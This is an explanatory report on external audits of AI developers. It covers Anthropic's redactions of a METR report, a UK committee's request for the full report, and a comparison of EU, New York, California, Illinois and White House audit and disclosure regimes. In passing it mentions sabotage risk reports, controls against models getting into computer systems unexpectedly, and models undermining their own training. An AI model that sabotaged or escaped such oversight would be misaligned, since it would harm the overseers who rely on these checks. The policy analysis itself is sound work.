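In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, according to Brinsa. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators pointed to a factor of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

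Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its best estimate, and the company had a reason to think that estimate was too high, which counts in its favour. But a reader who learns only that a factor is below two could as easily imagine 1.2 as 1.97, which rounds to 2.0 at one decimal place. The difference also matters for a safety decision, because METR thinks it is plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

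The words "roughly two" would probably not have helped a competitor. The underlying measurements may well be sensitive, but Anthropic could have kept those private and still told readers how close the estimate was. Vague wording can also be harder to notice than a blacked-out passage, so an auditor who compares the public and private versions should look for lost precision as well as missing text.

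The August figure and METR's November estimate measure different things. Anthropic compared the speed of its research with how fast it would go without AI, while METR compared the rate of improvement in autumn 2026 with that of an earlier period and included every cause. Both figures are close to two, and both could be right.

### The request from the British Parliament

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for METR's complete report. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Byrne gave Anthropic the option of explaining each redaction separately instead. He wanted an answer by 4 December.

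Anthropic refused on that date in a letter from Pip White, its head of UK and Ireland, headed *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). She wrote that Anthropic could not give the committee the full report or the omitted parts because the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers move faster. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. The company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

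Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show the report to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He said that the pace of AI development and AI's role in improving itself were matters of significant public interest, and that Anthropic had called the findings serious. He added that White's reasoning reinforced concerns that frontier companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

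White's letter gives one reason for all the redactions, not the separate explanations that Byrne had offered to accept. Anthropic could have partly provided these without revealing any secrets, by stating the reason for each redaction and the conclusion it affected. METR's table already includes some of this information.

Her stated reason can also be read in two ways. Publishing evidence that would help rivals train better models could cost Anthropic money, but it could also speed up a technology that Anthropic wants the whole industry to develop more slowly. Byrne sees the commercial motive, and Anthropic could reply that the safety motive is just as real. Outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more for any particular passage.

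Neither motive explains very well why a few legislators couldn't read the report privately. Anthropic's best argument would be the risk of a leak, which White did not mention. The risk is real, because in December 2018 another Commons committee published internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed. Anthropic may also expect that if it gives the report to one parliament, others will ask for it.

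Anthropic's agreement with METR is only modest evidence that METR is right. Companies usually dispute findings that hurt them, so agreement with such a finding can be reassuring. This finding worries legislators, but it may please investors, who would like to hear that a company's research is getting faster.

### Between publication and secrecy

If leaks are the obstacle, Anthropic could let two or three committee members read the report with a technical adviser at its office, instead of sending a copy. They would take away only notes that both sides had checked for secrets. Anthropic could also show the report to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body it already works with on the safety and security of its models. The Institute could then tell the committee whether the missing evidence supports METR's conclusions. The second option seems more useful, because most legislators couldn't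 assess measurements of reinforcement learning on their own.

The public would still have to trust someone else's account, but it would no longer have to rely on METR alone. A government body has different interests from a non-profit that needs Anthropic's permission to return. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would solve the problem of Anthropic refusing, but Congress would still need rules to protect what it obtained.

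*METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, a short summary of a preliminary METR note, mentions sharing information with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. METR acknowledges that disclosure requirements could leak competitive information or give developers a reason not to look for risks. Sharing information confidentially reduces the danger of leaks, but a company might still prefer not to create a document that a regulator could ask to see.

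A company can also have someone else review its redactions. Anthropic did this with its pilot sabotage report in 2025, when it gave METR the full and redacted text and asked for a public opinion on the cuts. METR examined the scope of the cuts, whether Anthropic's stated reasons for them were right, whether they reasonably balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any of METR's disagreements with the report depended on what was cut.

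METR found the redactions reasonable but recommended that Anthropic summarise some missing information about how its models' abilities differed. In the final version, Anthropic stated that it had given METR some details about a later model and an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. Readers still didn't get the estimate, but they learned what kind of evidence METR had relied on.

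In March 2026 METR applied the same criteria to five redactions in Anthropic's next sabotage report. Anthropic had labelled four of them as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR pointed out that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that the safety redaction was partly about operational security. It agreed that fully disclosing any of the passages would do Anthropic some harm and give the public little information about the risk. But it thought Anthropic could release some information from one of the passages with little harm.

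These are small corrections, but a company has a reason to choose its labels carefully if it expects someone to check them. METR couldn't review the November cuts independently, because they were made to its own report. Another organisation would have to read the full text and decide whether each cut was justified. Its job would also be harder than METR's was in March, since the public would learn a good deal from the missing evidence. The reviewer needs the right to publish its disagreement, even if the company still makes the final decision.

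Some secrets lose their value with time. A figure for the computing power behind one model may be of little use to competitors once several newer models have appeared, while a training method could remain valuable for years. The company and the auditor could therefore agree on a date to release each redacted passage, or at least to reconsider the redaction, and print these dates in the redaction summary.

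Delayed release would come too late for a committee that has to decide now whether to legislate. It would still let experts check whether METR had read the evidence correctly, which would help them judge its next report. Auditors also have more reason to be careful with evidence they know others will eventually see. Personal data and instructions for making a toxin don't become harmless on a predictable date, so the auditor should leave them out permanently.

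## Meeting legal duties to file or publish

Anthropic could refuse to show METR's full report to the British committee because Byrne had only asked for it. A law can leave a company less choice by specifying who must undergo an audit, what the regulator receives, when the public gets a version of the report, and what the company may remove from it. Laws of this kind already cover large online platforms and hiring tools. Frontier developers' legal duties are mostly to publish their own safety documents, and the first American requirement that they hire an auditor doesn't take effect until 2028.

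### The yearly audit of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, requires audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. These companies use AI to rank posts, choose adverts and remove content, so their auditors examine algorithms as well as areas such as complaint handling. Article 37 governs the audit and Article 42 governs publication.

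The platform must have an audit at least once a year, and it chooses and pays the auditor. Cen and Alur note that the same firm can't do the job for more than ten consecutive years. The platform can't hire a firm that sold it other services on the same matters in the previous 12 months, and the firm must promise not to sell it any for 12 months afterwards. The fee can't depend on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer questions, so it can't bargain over access as OpenAI did with its assessors.

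The auditor then reaches a conclusion on each of the platform's duties and gives an overall opinion, which is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Under the Commission's detailed rules, a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that fails one duty therefore gets the same overall opinion as one that fails twenty, so readers learn much more from the separate conclusions.

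Unless the opinion is positive, the law requires the auditor to recommend specific measures and a timeframe for carrying them out. Certification auditors may not make such recommendations. The platform has one month from receiving the recommendations to adopt an audit implementation report setting out the measures it will take. It can reject a recommendation, but it must give its reasons and describe what it is doing instead. The implementation report resembles the management response in an internal report, except that the public can read it.

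Under Article 42, the platform must send both reports "without undue delay" to the Commission and the national regulator in the country where it is based. It must publish them within three months of receiving the audit report, together with its own assessment of the risks its service creates and the measures it has taken against them. Before publishing, it may remove confidential information and anything that could weaken the security of its service, undermine public security or harm users. The authorities still get the complete reports, with a statement of the reasons for each removal.

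Suppose a platform receives its audit report on 1 September. The auditor has found that the platform's public archive of adverts is incomplete and recommends repairing it by 1 March. The platform must adopt its implementation report by 1 October and publish everything by 1 December. The public therefore learns of the fault while the platform may still be fixing it, which puts some pressure on the platform to finish on time.

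Article 37 does not require the auditor to return in March to test the archive. The next yearly audit will cover the same duty, so an auditor should test the archive then, but a failed repair could go unnoticed for months before that. A platform that wants to know sooner whether the repair worked has to arrange its own retest.

Cen and Alur give the law's maximum fine as 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission can investigate a platform regardless of what its auditor concluded. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million over its blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to its data.

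### What readers can learn from the platform audits

The first group of platforms published their audit reports in late November 2024. Large accountancy firms wrote most of them. EY, for example, audited both Google's and Meta's services. Some auditors declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. Article 37 allows this if the auditor explains why. Their reluctance to prejudge a live case is understandable, but readers had most reason to want an outside opinion on these duties.

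Some of the criteria are vague, which is a more lasting difficulty. The Act requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks such as harm to children or to elections, but sets no figures for these words. Under the Commission's rules, the platform gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor can criticise a weak benchmark, and the "positive with comments" opinion exists partly for this purpose. Even so, two platforms with the same problem could get different opinions because one had set itself a stricter benchmark. Raji and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to audit products against a company's own principles.

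The implementation reports are probably the most useful part of the system. A reader can take a promise from one year's report and look for the result in the next year's audit. No other regime described here provides a published response to each recommendation.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

Local Law 144 of 2021, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023, is much narrower. An employer or employment agency may not use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also tell candidates in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it on them.

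The employer has to publish a summary of the results on its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, and each group's selection rate and impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. For tools that give scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, the auditor compares how often members of each group score above the median. The figures must cover sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these, such as Hispanic women. The auditor may omit the impact ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

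Nothing has to go to the regulator, which is the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The full audit report can stay private.

Local Law 144 also sets no minimum ratio. If the invented hiring company had applicants in New York, it could have published its original ratio of 0.70 and kept using the tool without breaking that law. Other laws forbid discrimination, so the figure might have helped a rejected applicant to sue. But the company would not have had to publish the probable cause, propose a fix or set a date for one. Its summary would have covered only one part of the internal finding and left out everything an engineer needs.

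Leaving out a pass mark has some advantages. A low ratio does not prove discrimination, and a threshold of 0.80 would encourage employers to stop improving once they reached 0.81. Publishing the figures lets applicants and lawyers draw their own conclusions. But this only works if employers publish them, and the evidence on that is poor.

### How many employers complied

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents that the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, or fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

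The researchers do not conclude that the other employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it override a human decision. Each employer decides whether the rules cover its tool and doesn't have to tell anyone. An employer with no audit on its website may therefore use no such tool, think its tool falls outside the law, or be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell which explanation is correct.

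Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that fair, but employers with worse results had good reasons not to publish them. They could instead stop using the tool, decide that the law did not cover it, or risk a fine. Cen and Alur put the maximum fine at $1,500 per instance, which many employers would find cheaper than publishing a ratio of 0.60 that a plaintiff's lawyer could use against them. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to hiring tools in general.

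The definition also gives the invented company an incentive to choose a fix that could let it stop publishing audits. One possible fix was to have recruiters look again at rejected applicants who had career breaks. If the company gave those recruiters enough say, it could argue that the tool no longer decided anything by itself. The fix might help applicants, but nobody outside the company could check whether it did.

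In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's office published a review of how the city had enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two about hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025. It also looked at the websites of 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same 32 companies and identified at least 17 potential cases.

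Complaints may have been few partly because they were misdirected. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, 75% went to the wrong place. Applicants also rarely know that a tool rejected them, so enforcement that relies on their complaints was likely to find little. The 17 cases are only "potential" violations, because a website seldom reveals exactly how an employer uses a tool. Still, the gap between 17 cases and one at the same companies suggests that the city did not check very thoroughly.

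Much of the uncertainty would go away if employers had to either file each summary with the department or declare that they had no tool covered by the law. It would be easier to punish an employer for a false declaration than for saying nothing.

### The EU's code for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause harm on a large scale, which it calls "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries this risk. These companies must assess and reduce the risks, and the Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to do so. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

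The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The code requires a signatory to have qualified outside evaluators test each model with systemic risk, in addition to its own tests, but does not require a yearly audit of the company. A company can skip outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the company searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is reasonable while so few organisations can do the work, but a company might also fail to find an evaluator because it offers poor terms.

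Each signatory sends two main documents to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The first is its safety framework, which explains how it manages risk in general. The second is a report on each model, normally due by the time the model goes on the market. The signatory may redact the AI Office's copy of the model report only if a national security law requires it to. It also passes on any reports by outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow, but the evaluators keep control of publication. A strict private contract could therefore limit even what the regulator sees.

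The public gets much less, because signatories publish summaries of the framework and the model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A company could reasonably disagree with its critics about when publication is "necessary", and the code gives outsiders no simple way to settle the disagreement.

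The code relies on companies to check their own fixes. At least once a year, a signatory must review whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed that framework. The signatory records any departures, plans corrections where needed, and sends the review to the AI Office. This is a kind of register of fixes, but the code does not require an outsider to confirm that they worked.

### California's SB 53

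California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments and discloses the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

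A large developer can comply with SB 53 by reporting that it used no outside evaluators. Before passing the bill, legislators removed a requirement for yearly audits starting in 2030. If a developer does hire evaluators, the law does not require it to publish their reports or respond to their recommendations.

California receives some information that the public does not. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and large developers must also send it regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. In published documents, a developer may redact trade secrets and material whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

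*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Companies have most of the technical knowledge, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies gain powers to check their claims. The aim is to produce evidence for later policies without fixing rules too early. This is sensible in a field that changes so fast, but SB 53 does much more to support company disclosure than to help public bodies check what companies claim. The report itself recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

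New York's RAISE Act follows much the same plan, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It does not require audits either.

### Illinois and the first required audits

Illinois went further by requiring large frontier developers to undergo yearly compliance audits by third parties. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes the law as the first in the US to do so. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The rest of the law closely follows California's and New York's (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

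The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers must start filing statements about their ownership and contacts. They do not have to hire an auditor until 1 January 2028, or 90 days after they first count as large frontier developers, whichever is later. The thresholds of more than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue are the same as California's. A company that learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power could fall outside the law.

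The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, including whether it has complied with its own framework. This is narrower than judging whether its models are safe. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every model for hacking skills before staff use it, but forgets to test one. The auditor should report a deviation even if the model turns out to be harmless. If the framework didn't include that promise, the auditor may have nothing to report, however dangerous the model is. The law therefore gives developers some reason to promise less, although they must publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days.

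Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the results. The law does not define "financial interest". Owning the developer's shares would count, but it is less clear whether the rule would exclude a consultancy such as Accenture, which earns money by helping clients use Claude.

The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer can require auditors to read documents on its premises and restrict them from taking notes or keeping copies. These limits protect secrets, but an auditor who leaves with almost no records will find it hard to defend a disputed finding a year later.

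The law requires the report to state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. The report must also list the people involved, their conflicts of interest, the methods and the kind of information they reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign it. Most of the evaluation reports that *Audit Cards* scored left out conflicts of interest, so requiring their disclosure should improve on past practice.

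The developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, whereas Europe allows three months. The grounds for redaction match California's, and the developer again has to describe and justify what it removes. But the developer, not the auditor, writes these explanations, and it doesn't have to disclose whether a conclusion depends on the missing text. An auditor who wants to tell readers this still needs to negotiate the right to do so.

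State officials may see no more than the public does. The developer sends the redacted report to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General, who can also request access, but again to a version "with redactions". Another part of the law, however, exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so legislators evidently thought officials might obtain one. The Attorney General could perhaps do so during an investigation, but officials need to read the evidence to decide whether to investigate. The European rule, under which the authorities automatically get the full text, therefore seems much better.

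The auditor's report must include any recommendations for improving compliance, but the law does not require the developer to accept, answer or carry them out. It also does not require a follow-up report. The next year's auditor will examine the same duties, and the developer may want to correct a deviation before then, because breaking its own framework can lead to a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The fine is trivial for the largest developers, so embarrassment will probably matter more.

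The developer can also be fined for a materially false or misleading statement about how it has followed its framework, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. This could deter summaries that quote an auditor's one favourable sentence and omit the rest. Only the Attorney General can sue, however, and an auditor who spots a misleading summary may be bound by confidentiality. The law's whistleblower protections cover certain employees of the developer and do not mention outside auditors.

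The first reports covering a full year will not appear for some time. Under Illinois law, the duty to have a framework starts on the same day as the duty to hire an auditor, so an auditor working early in 2028 would have only a few weeks of compliance to examine. The law sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

### States that are preparing to regulate auditors

Two other states have begun to regulate who may carry out audits. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on the subject in 2026. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Senator Jerry McNerney's office calls SB 813 the first framework of its kind in the country.

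Working groups that a state agency must convene will set the details of SB 813 later. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on several of the bills, adds that AB 1405 bars anyone who hasn't registered from offering or conducting AI audits. A June 2026 version of that bill from the California Legislature gave the state until 1 January 2029 to set up the registry, where people could also report misconduct by auditors.

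These laws seem to regulate the supply of audits without requiring anyone to have one. They could still affect public reports, because a registry that can remove dishonest auditors would give readers some reason to trust an auditor's signature, which they now have to judge by reputation. A registry could also keep out small research groups if its fees are too high or its conditions too strict, which would be a problem because the field has few auditors.

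Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state should license independent auditors and to recommend a law. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill early in 2027. Until they pass one, developers and auditors in Virginia have no new duties.

### The White House accord

The federal government has no comparable statute. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. It commits the companies to robust internal controls and to having an independent external auditor assess whether they work. A committee of each company's board is to evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

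Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the government announced no way of enforcing it. The text leaves open the possibility of making the steps law later. For now, a company that misses a deadline breaks a promise to the president but does not violate a statute. It would risk embarrassment and perhaps political trouble. Consumer protection law might apply if the company falsely told customers that it had complied.

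The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the six companies and the White House published a timetable. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, reports that by 31 December 2026 each company is to have its own safety team and an outside auditor to "monitor model safety". By then, the companies are also to announce a process for implementing controls, including some to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance by the same date.

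Each company must hire its auditor up to a month before it must settle the standards that the auditor will presumably check. This could work well if the auditor uses that month to criticise weak drafts, although it would then be assessing standards it had helped to shape. The company could also hire an auditor first and decide afterwards what the audit will cover. The board committees are unlikely to have a finished audit by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for completing their work.

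The auditor's task has also become less clear. In September it was to assess whether a company's controls worked, which is a recognisable kind of audit that ends in a conclusion. The December wording, "monitor model safety", could mean anything from continuously watching training to occasionally reviewing test results. Under that wording, companies could also name an evaluator they already use, such as METR at Anthropic or Apollo Research at OpenAI, even though the existing agreements cover only part of each company's controls.

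The accounts of the accord and of the December timetable mention no duty to publish anything. The audit reports go to a committee of the company's own board. Directors need to see them, but they could already order an audit and read the results. The accord also sets no rules on what the auditor may disclose, what the company may redact or whether it must respond to recommendations. Companies and auditors will settle these points in private contracts, so one company could publish a long report and another could publish nothing without either breaking its promise.

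The accord still has some value because six competitors have publicly accepted that outsiders should check their controls, which will make it harder for any of them to argue that such checks are impossible. Some of the auditors may also negotiate good terms. But the accord may not satisfy Illinois. The state will accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own rules only if that document requires equivalent independent audits, and a voluntary promise that doesn't specify what the report must contain falls well short of this.

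### The regimes compared

The table gives the position on 5 December 2026. "Fixes" covers both whether the auditor must propose them and whether anyone must track them.

| Regime and status | Who undergoes what | What the authorities receive | What the public receives | What the company may withhold from the public | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act: in force | Very large platforms and search engines, yearly independent audit | Complete audit and implementation reports, with reasons for any removals | Both reports, within three months of the audit report's arrival | Confidential information, and details that could harm security or users | The auditor must propose them unless the opinion is positive. The platform must respond within a month. |
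| New York City Local Law 144: in force | Automated hiring and promotion tools, yearly independent bias audit | Nothing automatically | Summary with selection rates and impact ratios | The rest of the audit | No duty to propose or track them |
| EU code of practice: in force for signatories | Models with systemic risk, outside evaluation with exceptions | Framework and model reports, almost always unredacted | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Commercially sensitive information and details that would weaken safeguards | The company reviews its own framework yearly and plans corrections |
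| California SB 53: in force | Frontier developers, but no required audit | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Frameworks and transparency reports | Trade secrets and security-sensitive material, with an explanation | No duty to act on outsiders' recommendations |
| New York RAISE Act: begins 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers, but no required audit | Incident reports | Frameworks and transparency reports | Much the same as in California | No duty to act on outsiders' recommendations |
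| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act: audits begin 1 January 2028 | Large frontier developers, yearly independent compliance audit | Redacted audit report | Summary and redacted report, within 30 days of the report's arrival | Trade secrets and security-sensitive material, with an explanation | The report includes any recommendations. The developer has no duty to respond. |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405: signed, with standards and registry still to come | Auditors, who will have to register | Auditors' registrations | Registry of auditors | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |
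| White House accord: voluntary, with auditors due by 31 December 2026 | Six signatory companies, external audit of internal controls | No stated duty to file the audit | No stated duty to publish | No stated limits | A board committee evaluates the reports. No stated duty to carry out fixes. |

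## Weighing how much to publish

Under most of these rules, the public gets less information than the authorities or the company's board. People in the debate mostly disagree about how much evidence should accompany an auditor's conclusions and who should decide. Few want auditors to publish everything or nothing.

### The case for publishing the evidence

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, makes one of the fullest recent arguments for openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Her premise is that people know very little about the risk of humans losing control of AI. In her view, companies' safety claims are too vague for an outsider to verify or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She therefore wants outside evaluators to concentrate on producing new evidence, as scientists do, and to publish as much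 of it as they can. OpenAI's assessors instead test specific claims that the company has written.

Under Cotra's approach, readers would still have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but they could form their own view on the difficult scientific questions. She thinks this would also help companies learn from one another. Competitors find it hard to share details privately, for social and legal reasons, so they study each other's public reports. Those reports rarely contain enough detail to copy a safety method. Publication would also let outside scientists take part in setting safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but would gain much less than company staff from faster progress, so Cotra expects them to balance safety and speed differently.

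Her last argument is that publication lets people evaluate the auditors. This seems the strongest of the three because it doesn't depend on how companies react. If an auditor publishes only a verdict, readers can't tell a careful investigation from a careless one. *Outsider Oversight* cites a study of how the accountancy firm PwC inspected working conditions in factories. The inspections missed several major violations, partly because managers screened the information and interviews beforehand, and PwC's confidentiality kept other researchers and campaigners from checking its work.

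Publication can also help people outside the industry make decisions. Car buyers can look up crash test results in a public database. Shares in the drug company SuperGen fell sharply after the US Food and Drug Administration revealed that the company had overstated how safe and effective its cancer drug was. Both examples involve specific results from testers or regulators whom the public already trusted. An investor would find it much harder to interpret a report on whether a model might undermine its own training.

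Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything, because they have limited time and companies need to protect intellectual property. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack explained its methods but left out its prompts and code. She still tells careful readers of the report that "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine". METR's November report on Anthropic was so heavily redacted that readers can't interpret it as well as METR can.

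### The case for confidentiality

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sets out how the leading developers viewed outside assessment a year before they made public promises to evaluators. The Forum presents it as a supplement to a company's own safety work. It says assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary", follow confidentiality agreements, and show that they can protect sensitive information before they see any.

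The Forum warns that detailed documentation of safeguards could help someone defeat them, and that repeating a company's tests exactly might reveal valuable techniques. It also points out that assessors design and analyse their tests differently because the field lacks technical standards. Results are therefore hard to compare, and a reader of two published scores could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

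The Forum wants assessors to report their results comprehensively and be open about limitations, and it calls for protocols for sharing findings while protecting commercial secrets. However, its principles for effective assessment include confidentiality agreements but not a right to publish. The Forum was describing its members' practices rather than setting rules, so the members may not have agreed on such a right. By October 2026, when Reuters reported on the private negotiations, the right to publish had become the main point of contention.

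Legislators have mostly chosen a position between Cotra's and the Forum's. The EU's Digital Services Act and Liam Byrne's request to Anthropic both reflect the idea that public bodies should see the full report even if the public can't. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* requires public disclosure "at least in some restricted form", with the amount depending on the context. These positions are sensible, but whoever applies them still has to make the hardest decisions.

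### An early test of public naming

The best-known evidence that publicity leads to fixes comes from facial analysis software. In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested whether products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++, correctly classified faces as male or female. Their study, *Gender Shades*, used photographs of members of parliament, with far more women and darker-skinned people than most collections of faces at the time. All three products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women.

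The researchers sent their paper privately to the companies on 19 December 2017, without naming any of them in it. On 9 February 2018 the *New York Times* reported the results with the companies' names. In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. In the table, the "gap" is the difference between the highest and lowest error rates among groups defined by both sex and skin type.

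| Company | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named in 2018) | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| IBM (named in 2018) | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Megvii (named in 2018) | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Amazon (not in the first study) | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |
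| Kairos (not in the first study) | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women but no lighter-skinned men.

The comparison can't show that publicity caused the improvements. Nobody had run the test on Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may also have been improving, perhaps from a worse starting point. The researchers also didn't choose the companies at random. They added Kairos because it had publicly discussed the first study, so it had felt some of the pressure too.

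Microsoft and IBM both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, which is good evidence that the study influenced them. It is less clear whether they were responding to the publicity or to the private warning. IBM already had updated results when Buolamwini presented the study on 24 February, only two weeks after the newspaper article, so it had probably started work before the findings were public. But IBM had reason to expect publication. The researchers could have separated the two effects only if some companies had received the results privately and known that nobody would publish them.

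The episode more strongly supports independent retesting. IBM built its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured about 17%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%. Without the second audit, the public would have had only IBM's figure.

*Gender Shades* could also be published without the companies' permission, because any developer could buy access to the products. Most audits of frontier developers lack this advantage. A company that expects an embedded evaluator to name its faults can refuse to let the evaluator in.

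### Which audits led to change

In *AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022, along with examples of audits by journalists, campaigners, governments, consultancies and law firms. They found that only some audits led to results such as a product change, a fine or a new law.

Journalists' audits had the most impact. Some led to legal action or ended the use of a harmful system, such as an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that favoured rich patients in cities. Among academic audits, those that publicly named a company and attracted press coverage tended to produce the most visible changes. Audits also seemed to have more effect when they specified whom they were criticising and what should change.

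However, public audits are also the easiest to trace. One law firm in the review markets its work as "privileged and confidential", so Birhane and colleagues could not tell what it had achieved. A private audit that led to an excellent fix would look the same to them as one the client ignored. The Belfer Center's study of public responses has the same weakness. Journalists may also choose cases likely to cause outrage. The review therefore shows that public audits can work, but not that they work better than private ones.

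Publication also seems to have more effect when somebody can act on it, such as a regulator with the power to demand an answer. Otherwise, a company can wait for the bad publicity to pass. HireVue announced that it would stop using facial analysis in its hiring assessments, but only after a campaign group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, had filed a formal complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission.

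Food inspectors have published their results for much longer, with mixed success. *Outsider Oversight* cites a Berlin study in which compulsory publication made food businesses more likely to follow the rules, but other researchers found similar schemes ineffective. A study of restaurant grading in ten jurisdictions found the grades inflated and inconsistent. One scheme also took inspectors' time away from more serious hazards.

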